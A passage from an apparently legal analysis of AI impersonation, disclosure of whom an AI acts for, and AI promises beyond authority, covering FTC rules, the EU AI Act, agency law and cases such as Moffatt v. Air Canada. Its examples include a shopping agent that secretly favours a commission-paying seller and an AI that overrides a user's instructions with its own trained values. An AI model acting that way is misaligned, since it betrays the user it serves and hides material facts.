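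On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) again sought comments on impersonation, this time about online platforms. In its notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency blames search engines and social media for amplifying scams because they "profit from optimizing online ads" whether or not the advertiser is legitimate. *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that the announcement proposed no specific changes. Comments were due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. A rule on advertising could mean fewer people reach a fraudulent chatbot, but it would not change what the chatbot may claim to be.

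Although the rule has no general ban on impersonating individuals, it covers some cases. If an AI clones the voice of a bank's chief executive to sell customers a fake investment, it breaks the rule by posing as an officer of a business. The rule does not cover an AI that clones a grandson's voice and begs for bail money. The FTC considers this illegal under the FTC Act anyway, but would have to take the slower route to refunds.

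### California's online impersonation offence

Section 528.5 of California's Penal Code, in force since 2011, makes it a crime to knowingly impersonate another actual person without consent, on a website or by other electronic means, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation must be credible, meaning that someone believed it or would reasonably have believed it. The maximum punishment is a $1,000 fine and a year in jail, and anyone who suffers loss can sue for compensation or an injunction.

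The purpose requirement makes the offence much narrower than the FTC's rule. A man commits the offence if he builds a chatbot in his former wife's name and has it send insulting messages to her colleagues. The prosecutor has to prove the man's purpose, since the chatbot has none. If a model unexpectedly claimed to be a real person while talking to a customer, the operator would not have acted knowingly, and the offence would not apply unless the operator let it continue for one of the listed purposes.

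In 2024, Drew Crecente discovered that a Character.AI user had created a chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed it after the family complained. Section 528.5 might not have applied to the chatbot's creator. A prosecutor would have had to show that the creator meant to harm, frighten or defraud someone, not only that the chatbot had caused her father pain, and to persuade a court that "another actual person" includes the dead.

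This requirement protects innocent uses. A student who builds a chatbot of a living senator to practise for a debate does not commit the offence, even if a classmate briefly mistakes it for the senator. But the requirement gives people little help when others use their identities carelessly or for entertainment.

### Replicas that answer back

Those people can also use digital-replica laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people control over their likeness and their voice, including simulations of it. It covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised this. Offering the public an AI that chats in a singer's cloned voice without permission could therefore break the act even if no one is defrauded. The act also covers companies that supply tools whose primary purpose is to make such unauthorised copies, which is a narrower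 version of the supplier liability that the FTC set aside.

Permission is harder to define for an interactive replica than for a recording, because an actor can review a recorded advertisement before approving it but can't review in advance everything a replica will say in conversation. A California law in force since 2025 covers contract terms that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

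Under this law, it would be risky for a contract to describe the replica's permitted use as "any use in connection with customer service". A better contract would specify the products and languages, and the subjects that the replica must refuse to discuss. But if a lawyer negotiated the contract on the terms the law requires, even a vague clause might be enforceable.

These laws mainly protect the person whom the AI copies, not the people who talk to the copy. An operator who has an actor's permission can comply with them even if every caller believes they are talking to the actor.

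### The European label on deep fakes

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act protects the audience by requiring anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty falls on the deployer, not the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a deployer by responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, not by technical control. A company remains the deployer when contractors run a replica under its responsibility and control.

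A deep fake is an AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The resemblance must be close but need not be exact. This condition connects the label to impersonation. People give weight to a familiar face or voice because they trust the person it belongs to, and a copy exploits that trust. Content can be a deep fake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone.

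The Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include anyone who could plausibly exist, so a realistic avatar of nobody in particular can be a deep fake. This stretches the Act's wording, and a company could argue in court that an invented person is not an "existing" one. On the Commission's reading, Sophie's natural-sounding voice might need a label even though Northgate did not copy it from anyone. Northgate's opening announcement that Sophie is an AI could probably satisfy both duties.

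The EU AI Act's definition of a deep fake covers images, audio and video but not text, so messages that a chatbot types in the name of a government minister are not deep fakes. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for text published to inform the public, but it does not apply to a reply that only one user sees. Under Article 50(1), the chatbot must still disclose that it is an AI, and other laws have to deal with its use of the minister's name.

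Deployers must disclose deep fakes even in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission wants "evidently" read strictly, and the full disclosure duty applies if a work both informs and entertains. A museum that lets visitors question a talking replica of a dead painter about the painter's life would therefore be wise to label the replica fully.

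The guidelines' examples show where the lines fall:

| Content | Deep fake? | Disclosure under Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters discussing the news | Yes | Full |
| A realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product | Yes | Full |
| Simulations of real people in a video game | Yes | Lighter |
| An altered image that mocks a politician's decisions | Yes | Lighter |
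| Talking mice in a cheese advertisement | No | None |
| AI voices for fictional characters, if listeners are not deceived about the narrator | No | None |

Labelling an unlawful replica does not make it lawful. The deployer must also respect data protection law and the person's rights over their image and voice, even in satire. The deployer does not have to state on the label whether the person agreed, so a viewer can learn that a celebrity's face is artificial without knowing whether the celebrity approved the message.

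### A tax office, an actor and a bank

Suppose an AI phones people, claims to be the Internal Revenue Service and demands immediate payment of back taxes. This is the kind of fraud the FTC wrote its rule for. A court would be unlikely to accept the defence that taxes are not "goods or services", because the FTC used fraudsters posing as the tax service to illustrate the problem. A person who pretends to be a federal official in order to demand money also commits a federal crime. Section 528.5 adds little unless the AI uses the name of a real official, because a tax office is not an "actual person" in the ordinary sense.

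A harder case is a private tax-filing company whose AI answers with "Tax helpline, how can I help?" The greeting may be true, but if the company's website has an eagle and a blue seal at the top, callers may reasonably conclude that they have reached the government. The rule covers such implied claims. The company could avoid the problem by having the AI give the company's name and say that it is not a government service.

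In the second example, a well-known actor licenses Northgate to use an AI version of his voice, which greets callers using his name. Section 528.5 does not apply because he has consented, and the digital-replica laws give him no grounds for complaint as long as Northgate keeps to the contract. In the EU, the replica is still a deep fake, and Northgate would have to label it in full because a claims line is not evidently a work of art. Northgate could tell callers what they need to know by having the replica say, "I'm an AI version of his voice."

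An actor's consent to the use of their voice is no defence to a charge of deceptive advertising if the replica's statements are false. If the replica told a caller, "Northgate paid for my own knee operation within a week", and the actor had never had such an operation, Northgate would have invented a testimonial.

Suppose a bank lets a contractor run an AI system from the contractor's own offices, and the AI rings a customer and says it is "calling from your bank". The statement is literally false, but the bank approved the call, which is what matters to the customer. The FTC's rule treats agents as officers of a business, and its examples of impersonation include using a company's mark "without authorization". A contractor that keeps to the task the bank gave it is therefore probably not posing falsely, and the rule does not require it to give its own name.

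A contractor's AI that says it is calling "from your bank" makes a false claim of affiliation if the contractor goes beyond what the bank agreed to. This would happen if the bank hired the contractor to remind people about overdue card payments and the AI also offered them a loan from another lender. It would also happen if the contractor kept making the calls after its contract ended. The FTC could pursue the contractor, but the FTC Act excludes banks, which other regulators oversee.

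In the EU, the bank would be the deployer if the contractor ran the AI on the bank's behalf and under its control. If the bank had only ordered a calling campaign and let the contractor decide whether and how to use AI, the contractor would be the deployer. The customer would hear the same words in either case, or from a fraudster. Requiring automated callers to identify the business behind a call can help honest companies distinguish themselves, but the customer's safest check is still to hang up and ring the number on the back of the card.

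## Saying on whose behalf the AI acts

The rules on impersonation forbid a business to let its AI name the wrong principal, but most allow the AI to name nobody. The law of agency treats human representatives in much the same way. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit but has no general duty to tell the other side who the principal is.

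### Three kinds of principal

Suppose Ruth, an art dealer, buys a painting from a gallery on behalf of a collector. Section 1.04 of the Restatement classifies the collector by what the gallery knows, or has reason to know, when it deals with Ruth. If the gallery knows she is buying for the collector, the collector is a disclosed principal. If she mentions a client but gives no name, the collector is an unidentified principal. If the gallery thinks she is buying for herself, the collector is an undisclosed principal.

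Sections 6.01 to 6.03 settle who is a party to the contract, provided that Ruth had authority to buy and nobody agreed otherwise.

| Kind of principal | What the gallery knows | Whom the gallery can hold to the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Ruth is buying for this collector | The collector |
| Unidentified | Ruth is buying for someone | The collector and Ruth |
| Undisclosed | Nothing about a principal | The collector and Ruth |

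Open Casebook's teaching note *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) gives the reason for making Ruth liable in the last case: the gallery thought it was contracting with her.

According to a business law textbook from Lumen Learning, an agent does not have to reveal that there is a principal, and often does not. Buyers can have good reasons for secrecy. In the 1960s Disney bought the land for its Florida resort through companies that did not carry its name, because the owners would have asked a much higher price if they had known Disney was the buyer.

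Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2001) offers an economic explanation for why the gallery can end up with a contract with a collector it has never heard of. When an agent makes a contract that the principal regrets, someone has to bear the loss, as after an accident, and it makes sense to place it on whoever could have avoided it most easily. The collector chose Ruth and can give her instructions, whereas the gallery cannot take precautions against someone it doesn't know exists. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an undisclosed principal also cannot rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the other side would reasonably have expected.

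If an agent doesn't say whom they are buying for, the seller can sue the agent if the principal doesn't pay. Riedl and Desai argue that this liability encourages disclosure. An agent who names the principal normally isn't a party to the contract, and the seller can check whether the principal is able to pay.

Lying about a principal can also let the other side escape the contract. Section 6.11 allows this if an agent for an undisclosed principal falsely denies acting for anyone, and the agent or the principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal. Suppose a farmer has publicly refused to sell to a mining company. If the company's agent assures him that she is buying the farm for herself, and he sells, he can undo the sale. Section 6.11 would not apply if the agent had said nothing about a principal. Read literally, it also would not cover a farmer who would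 have sold to the company, but at a higher price, though he might have a claim under the general law of misrepresentation.

### Where the analogy to AI fails

The rules on silence depend on the other side being able to sue the agent. If an AI buys the painting without naming its user, the gallery can't sue the AI as it could sue Ruth. It could still sue the user, who bought the painting using the AI as a tool, but it would have to find the user first.

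Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables so that someone can resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses money and has no customer to pursue, though it could try the bot's developer if it can work out who that is. The restaurant may be happy to take bookings from an AI that represents a regular customer, but it can't tell that AI from a reseller's bot unless the AI names its principal.

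The problem is smaller in most online shopping. The seller's website takes a name, an address and a card number before it accepts an order, and a bank backs the payment. Riedl and Desai expect these systems to give sellers most of the information they need about an AI's principal. The systems don't help with dealings that come before payment or involve none. For example, an AI can spend a week negotiating a low price with a supplier, who then has nobody to hold to the agreement.

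Developers already train models to be honest, and Riedl and Desai propose extending that training so that models disclose both that they are AI and whom they represent. A model could not learn its principal's name from training, though, and a user who wants to stay hidden can give it a false one.

#### Whose agent is it?

A second difficulty is that several parties influence what an AI does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, uses the term "shadow principals" for the companies that design, build and market an AI agent, which keep influencing its actions while it purportedly acts for the user. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, and argues that current agency law cannot deal with it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the term to platforms and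 advertisers as well as developers. *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, application developers and users, and concludes that agency law's model of one principal and one agent no longer fits.

An AI that named everyone on that list would tell the other side very little. Someone can also influence an agent without being its principal. Ruth's old employer may have taught her to prefer certain painters, but she doesn't buy for that employer. The parties worth naming are those who can direct the AI in the transaction at hand or who gain from its outcome. A company that only trained the model would usually do neither, while an advertiser that pays for each sale would gain from the outcome.

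Some of the influence has no beneficiary. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI to buy a phonograph for less than $500. The AI passes over the cheapest seller for one that has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values in the AI's training. The user pays extra because of someone else's values. To reveal this, the AI would have to explain its choice, because it has no other principal to name.

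*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) adds that the usual ways of keeping agents loyal do not transfer well to AI. A company can tie a manager's pay to its profits, but money does not motivate software. Penalties could deter an AI built to care about its own resources, but its interests could then conflict with the user's. Kolt finds limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue their own interests. The more immediate concern is that they come from profit-making companies and do not by default show users the undivided loyalty that the law expects of human agents.

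Agency law can still be useful despite these differences. Lee wants to adapt its tools, and Desai and Riedl propose treating it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can then implement by other means. The goal of disclosure applies easily to AI systems. The other party to a deal needs to know who will be responsible for it, especially when the representative cannot be.

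A disclosure that names one principal may still leave out a more important one. Many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. If the caller with the knee scan works for such an employer, Northgate handles her claim but the employer pays for it. "Sophie from Northgate Health" is true, but the caller may never learn that Northgate is acting on her employer's behalf.

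### The European Commission's reading of Article 50

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. In paragraph 31 of its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission adds that providers must design AI agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reasons are that people should be able to see where an agent's authority comes from and that someone should be accountable for what it does.

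Suppose Anna Keller tells her AI agent to find a hotel that will take her dog, and the agent emails a receptionist. Under Article 50(1) alone, the email has to reveal that an AI wrote it. Under paragraph 31, it also has to say that the AI is writing for Anna Keller. The same applies if her agent passes the job to a second AI, which then contacts the hotel. The paragraph also calls for the agent to disclose itself to Keller at key steps, for instance when it asks her to authorise a booking or relies on another AI's output.

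A footnote to the guidelines suggests that an agent could prove what it says with a digital identity wallet, which could hold electronic certificates of its identity and authorisations. The EU is introducing these wallets for people and has proposed them for businesses. Without some such proof, the receptionist has to rely on the AI's own statement.

#### Would a court agree?

The argument for paragraph 31 is that the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust a system. A receptionist who knows that an AI is asking about prices, but not whether it works for a guest or a rival hotel, cannot easily do either. The transparency duties are also meant to reduce impersonation and fraud, which often succeed because the victim is wrong about whom the other party represents.

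The wording of Article 50(1) is a serious obstacle to reading it as a duty to disclose on whose behalf an AI system acts. The article requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines themselves support this narrower reading. When they describe the substance of the notice, they refer only to the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party, and they apply that description to AI agents too.

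EU legislators had also required online advertising to name the principal more than twenty years before the AI Act, so a court could infer that they deliberately left this requirement out of Article 50. Because a breach can lead to a heavy fine, a company could argue that its duties should be set out in the Act itself rather than in non-binding guidelines.

Another difficulty is that Article 50(1) binds the provider, which knows that its product is an AI but may not know who will use it. The provider could add a field for the user's name, but it can't easily check what the user enters. Giving the name to every business the agent contacts could also conflict with data protection law, which limits the personal data that companies share to what is necessary. A woman who has left a violent partner might use an agent to ask about flats because she doesn't want landlords to have her name yet. The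 guidelines do not explain whether calling her "a private customer" would be enough at that stage.

Paragraph 31 would therefore probably not be upheld as an independent legal duty. The Commission's call for repeated reminders also goes beyond the Act's wording, but a reminder at least repeats what Article 50(1) requires people to be told, which is that they are dealing with an AI. The principal's identity is a separate fact. If the Court of Justice did accept paragraph 31, countries that recognise undisclosed principals, such as Ireland, would have a stricter rule for AI agents than for human ones. A developer buying up land there could use a human buyer who didn't reveal whom they were acting for, but an AI buyer would have to reveal it.

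Many providers may comply anyway, since a business's own assistant can do so in a few words. In some cases, consumer law is a firmer basis for requiring this disclosure, but it would not help a hotel that didn't know whose AI it was dealing with.

### Rules that already require a name

Older laws require some speakers to identify the person or organization they speak for, mostly when they are selling something. These laws apply to AI because they regulate the message, whatever kind of speaker delivers it.

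#### Online advertising in the EU

Under Article 6 of the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, people must be able to recognise a commercial communication for what it is and clearly identify the person or company on whose behalf it is made. The directive defines commercial communications as those designed to promote a business's goods, services or image, directly or indirectly. The definition excludes information that someone has compiled independently of the business, particularly without payment.

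If Northgate moved Sophie to a chat window on its website and Sophie recommended a partner's dental policy there, Article 6 would require the message to be recognisable as promotion and the partner to be identifiable. Article 6 applies only to online services, which under EU law generally do not include voice telephone services. It would therefore probably not apply if Sophie made the same recommendation on a call, though the consumer rules on invitations to purchase might still require the partner's name.

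The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that show advertisements to disclose on whose behalf each advertisement appears and, if someone else paid for it, who paid.

#### Automated calls in the United States

American telephone law required callers to name the responsible business long before anyone proposed making them reveal that they were AI. Under section 64.1200(b) of the federal communications regulations, an artificial or prerecorded voice message must state at the beginning who is responsible for initiating the call. A business must give the name it registered with state authorities, and the message must also include a telephone number for the business.

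In February 2024, a few weeks after calls using a clone of President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use such voices therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent and have to identify themselves. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to also disclose their use of AI.

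In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. The FCC's ruling on AI voices still stands, but a company sued under the Act can now ask the court to interpret it independently. It would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not "artificial", since it is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The company might do better to argue that a live conversation is not a "message".

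Sophie only answers calls, so the rule does not affect it. If Northgate had Sophie ring the caller back with a decision, Sophie would have to begin by giving the company's registered name. "Northgate Health" would not be enough if the company were registered under a different name.

The rule is less clear when a contractor's AI phones a bank's customers, because either company might be "responsible for initiating" the call. A neighbouring telemarketing provision is closer to a true duty to name the principal, because it requires the caller to name the person or entity on whose behalf it is calling. If the contractor's AI offered a customer a loan from another lender, it would have to name that lender.

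#### Mental health chatbots in Utah

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots deals directly with conflicts of interest. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the company presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. Such a chatbot may not advertise a specific product or service in a conversation unless it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product or service.

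Suppose a chatbot tells an anxious user that a certain weighted blanket might help him sleep. If the manufacturer pays for recommendations, the chatbot has to tell him so when it recommends the blanket. A general notice that the chatbot is an AI, or that the chatbot's company has commercial partners, would not reveal this agreement.

Besides requiring disclosure, Utah bars the company from using what the user writes to decide whether to show him an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The legislature evidently thought that someone who has just described his insomnia cannot properly judge a sales pitch based on that description, even if it is honestly labelled. The chatbot may still suggest that the user see a licensed professional.

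### A shopping agent with a commission

Suppose Leo asks an AI shopping agent from a company called Fetchwell to buy a particular dishwasher for no more than $900. The agent finds it at Harbour for $780 and at Alder for $840. Alder pays Fetchwell an 8% commission, and the agent buys from Alder. Leo pays $60 more than he needed to, and Fetchwell earns $67.20.

Leo must first show that someone owed him loyalty. The software did not, because it is not a legal person. Fetchwell is a legal person, and could be his agent if it agreed to act on his behalf and under his control. Its terms of service may well state that it is not his agent. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) explains that courts consider such statements but never treat them as decisive, and look at the actual relationship. Fetchwell would argue that it merely supplies a tool, like a price comparison website. Leo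 could answer that a comparison website does not choose a shop and spend his money there.

Kleinberger also advises lawyers to ask whether someone is an agent with respect to a specific consequence. The example is Jaggers, the lawyer in *Great Expectations*, who brings Pip money from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. Fetchwell might likewise be Leo's agent for choosing and buying the dishwasher, but not for handling a later complaint about it.

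If Fetchwell is Leo's agent, taking the commission is a breach of duty unless he consented. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions. Consent removes the breach only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts it knows or should know. Agreeing to a line in the terms such as "we may earn commission from partners" could count as consent to commissions in general. But Leo would not learn from it that Harbour was selling the same machine for $60 less, probably the fact he would care about most. A disloyal agent normally has to hand over the profit, so Leo might recover the $67.20, which is more than he lost.

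Fetchwell's position is worse if it has also agreed to act for Alder. An agent with two principals in the same transaction must deal fairly with each and tell each that it also acts for the other. If the agent negotiates the price, it knows that Leo would pay up to $900, which Alder would like to know. But the law forbids an agent to use one principal's confidential information for someone else.

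Kolt raises a similar case in which a buyer's AI negotiates with a seller's AI and the same company runs both. Consent is one traditional answer to such conflicts, but Kolt doubts that a company could get it from all the principals of a popular system, who may number in the millions. This is a good objection to asking every user to agree on what the system should value, but it is weaker for a single purchase, where only the buyer and the seller need to consent and software can ask them both in seconds.

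Some disclosure rules would help Leo more than others. Paragraph 31 of the EU guidelines refers to "the person" on whose behalf an agent acts, as if there were only one, so the agent could tell Alder that it was buying for Leo without ever telling Leo about Alder's commission. Article 6 of the e-Commerce Directive fits better, because a recommendation that Alder pays for is hard to describe as independent. If the agent gave Leo a list of offers, EU consumer law would also forbid it to hide that Alder had paid for a higher place. In the United States, the FTC could treat the hidden commission as deceptive, but Utah's specific rule would not apply to the sale of a dishwasher.

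A useful disclosure would come before the purchase and read, "Alder charges $840 and pays Fetchwell $67.20 if you buy there. Harbour charges $780." Leo could then choose Harbour, or choose Alder because it delivers sooner. "I'm an AI shopping for you" would also be true, but it wouldn't help him choose between them.

Leo can complain only if he finds out, and nothing prompts him to look. Kolt discusses a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which Fetchwell would have to explain how buying from Alder served Leo's interests. This would be a heavy burden for a human agent who makes dozens of small choices a day, but a lighter one for software, which can automatically record the offers it found and the one it chose.

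## Saying what the AI may decide or promise

Suppose Sophie tells the caller that Northgate will pay her $1,400 bill for the knee scan. Northgate lets Sophie approve claims of up to $1,000 and leaves larger ones to a human reviewer, but the caller doesn't know that. If a human clerk had made the same promise, a court deciding whether Northgate had to keep it would look at the clerk's authority.

### Actual and apparent authority

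Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, agents have actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act as they do. The principal does not have to spell out every step. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no budget.

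A clerk who knows about the $1,000 limit has no actual authority to approve $1,400, but Northgate may still have to pay if the clerk had apparent authority. Section 2.03 requires the outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that the agent's belief matters for actual authority, while the outsider's belief matters for apparent authority. A limit that Northgate doesn't disclose therefore doesn't affect what the caller may reasonably believe.

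Without this rule, anyone dealing with a company's representative would have to check the representative's powers first. Singapore Law Watch points out that these checks would make business slower and more expensive. Dalley adds in *A Theory of Agency Law* that principals who choose to work through agents should not escape the consequences of that choice.

*4.6 Apparent Agency*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The clerk's own "I can approve that" would therefore not be enough to create apparent authority. The caller would have to point to Northgate's conduct, such as publishing the number as its claims line and putting the clerk on it. Most people would assume that someone on a claims line can approve an ordinary $1,400 claim, but not that they can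 double the caller's cover.

The jury instruction also requires the outsider to have relied on the appearance of authority to her detriment, which the Restatement's definition does not mention. This requirement could defeat the claim of the woman with the knee scan, because she had the scan before she rang and would have owed the hospital $1,400 whatever Sophie said. Someone who asked Sophie first and had the scan because of the answer would have a much stronger case.

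Actual authority fits AI awkwardly because it depends on what the agent believed, so a court would have to look instead at how Northgate configured Sophie. Apparent authority fits better because it depends on the caller's belief and Northgate's conduct. Even so, a court could apply it only by analogy, since Kleinberger states that a computer program cannot be an agent.

If Sophie is only a tool, its words are arguably Northgate's own. The rule that agents cannot vouch for their own authority would then not apply, and "I can approve that" would count as Northgate's statement about its own claims process. The caller might be better off with Sophie than with a human clerk, provided it was reasonable to believe Sophie.

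### The implied warranty of authority

When an agent without authority makes a promise, the outsider may end up with no contract. Under the implied warranty of authority in section 6.10 of the Restatement, people who claim to make a contract for someone else implicitly promise that they have the power to do so, and must compensate the outsider if they don't. In an old English case, a land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who had not authorised it. The owner refused to honour the lease, and the court made the land agent pay even though he had not been negligent.

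According to Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, an agent avoids this liability if they give clear notice that they do not warrant their authority, or if the outsider already knows that they lack it.

The warranty is the hardest of these rules to apply to AI, because it depends on being able to sue the agent. This matters little to Sophie's caller, who can sue Northgate, but it matters more when a user sends an AI to deal with strangers. Suppose Leo's shopping agent ignores his $900 limit and orders a dishwasher from Harbour for $1,100. If a court decided that Leo was not bound by the order because the software had exceeded his instructions, Harbour would need someone else to sue.

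*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that the company providing an AI agent could be the user's legal agent, but only if the company took full responsibility for what the software does. The paper rejects treating the software as the company's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests above those of the company that appointed it, and AI systems can't reliably do either.

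On that view, Harbour could claim against Fetchwell, the company behind Leo's agent, under the warranty. Fetchwell would probably respond by notifying every seller, through its software, that it does not warrant the agent's authority and that they should check with the user. Sellers would learn that they were taking a risk, but not what the user had authorised.

### Contracts made by software

Electronic-contract law lets courts avoid many of these difficulties. The main American model is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers "electronic agents", which are automated programs and not agents in the legal sense. Such a program can form a contract with a person or with another program. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, as in the model, two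 programs can do this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions.

The official commentary explains that the intention needed for a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine. A business therefore cannot escape a sale by proving that no human decided to make it. Human customers can accept by taking an action, such as clicking "buy", that they are free not to take and have reason to know will complete the deal.

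Section 14 provides that a contract "may" be formed, so not every output is binding. Ordinary contract law governs the terms and the effect of mistakes. The section also contains no test of whether the program stayed within its instructions. If Harbour's sales AI offered the $780 dishwasher for $390, Harbour could not rely on the lack of human approval and would have to argue that the price was a mistake. That argument would be much stronger at $7.80, because any buyer would realise the price was wrong. Some businesses absorb the loss. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices his AI had quoted to customers and kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

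Sophie's promise fits section 14 less well than a sale does. The section covers dealings in which no individual ordinarily reviews what one side's system does, and Northgate has a human reviewer for claims over $1,000. Northgate could argue that the approval was not automated. The caller would answer that she knew nothing about the reviewer, and the dispute would again depend on what she could reasonably believe.

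### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false assurance is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal relied on neither agency law nor electronic-contract law.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

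Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline's argument would also have freed it from liability for what its human employees told customers.

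Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently gave wrong or misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and caused a loss. The main dispute was about reliance, because the correct policy was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never submitted the relevant part of them.

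The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. Based on the fares listed in the decision, the damages should have been $670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

Rivers compensated Moffatt for a loss caused by careless information. He did not find that Air Canada had agreed to give a refund or that the chatbot had authority to offer one. Sophie's caller had already had her scan, so she could not show the kind of loss Moffatt did unless Sophie's answer led her to do something costly, such as miss the deadline for an appeal.

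If a claim is based on negligence, the operator can also argue that it took reasonable care. Rivers did not explain what the airline should have done, and the airline offered no information about how its chatbot worked. A company with good records of its testing might have a stronger defence.

Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision a milestone, though an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* expresses doubt that small claims courts will set the lasting rules on AI and corporate liability. The ruling is persuasive mainly because the airline's position was weak.

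### Decisions in 2026

A Chinese court took a different approach in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that a user named Liang asked an AI about a university in June 2025, and the AI invented a campus and insisted it existed. When Liang produced contrary evidence, the AI said it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the AI promised 100,000 yuan and Liang sued its developer for 9,999.

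The court rejected the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI has no legal capacity and cannot express an intention that the law recognises. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that, under the ruling, the AI's promise does not express the provider's intention either, and an AI cannot act as the provider's agent or representative. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the court also found that Liang had not proved any harm and that nobody had authorised the AI to make binding promises.

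Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia or the United States too. Few people would reasonably believe that a developer had offered to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a university, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares. The Chinese court's reasoning is more troubling than its result because, applied literally, it would free an insurer from every approval its AI gave, even one within the limit the insurer had set. The finding on authorisation can be read more narrowly, because Northgate did authorise Sophie to approve claims up to $1,000.

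A German ruling is closer to *Moffatt*. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. It rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources, much as Rivers had rejected the airline's argument about the linked page. The case concerned harm to the publishers' reputation, so it supports holding companies responsible for what their AI says but does not settle whether an AI's promise is a contract.

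Other disputes never reach a judgment. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too generous. Under ordinary contract law, a business can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, so the customer's rights may depend on how quickly they accepted.

### Keeping the promise or stating the limit

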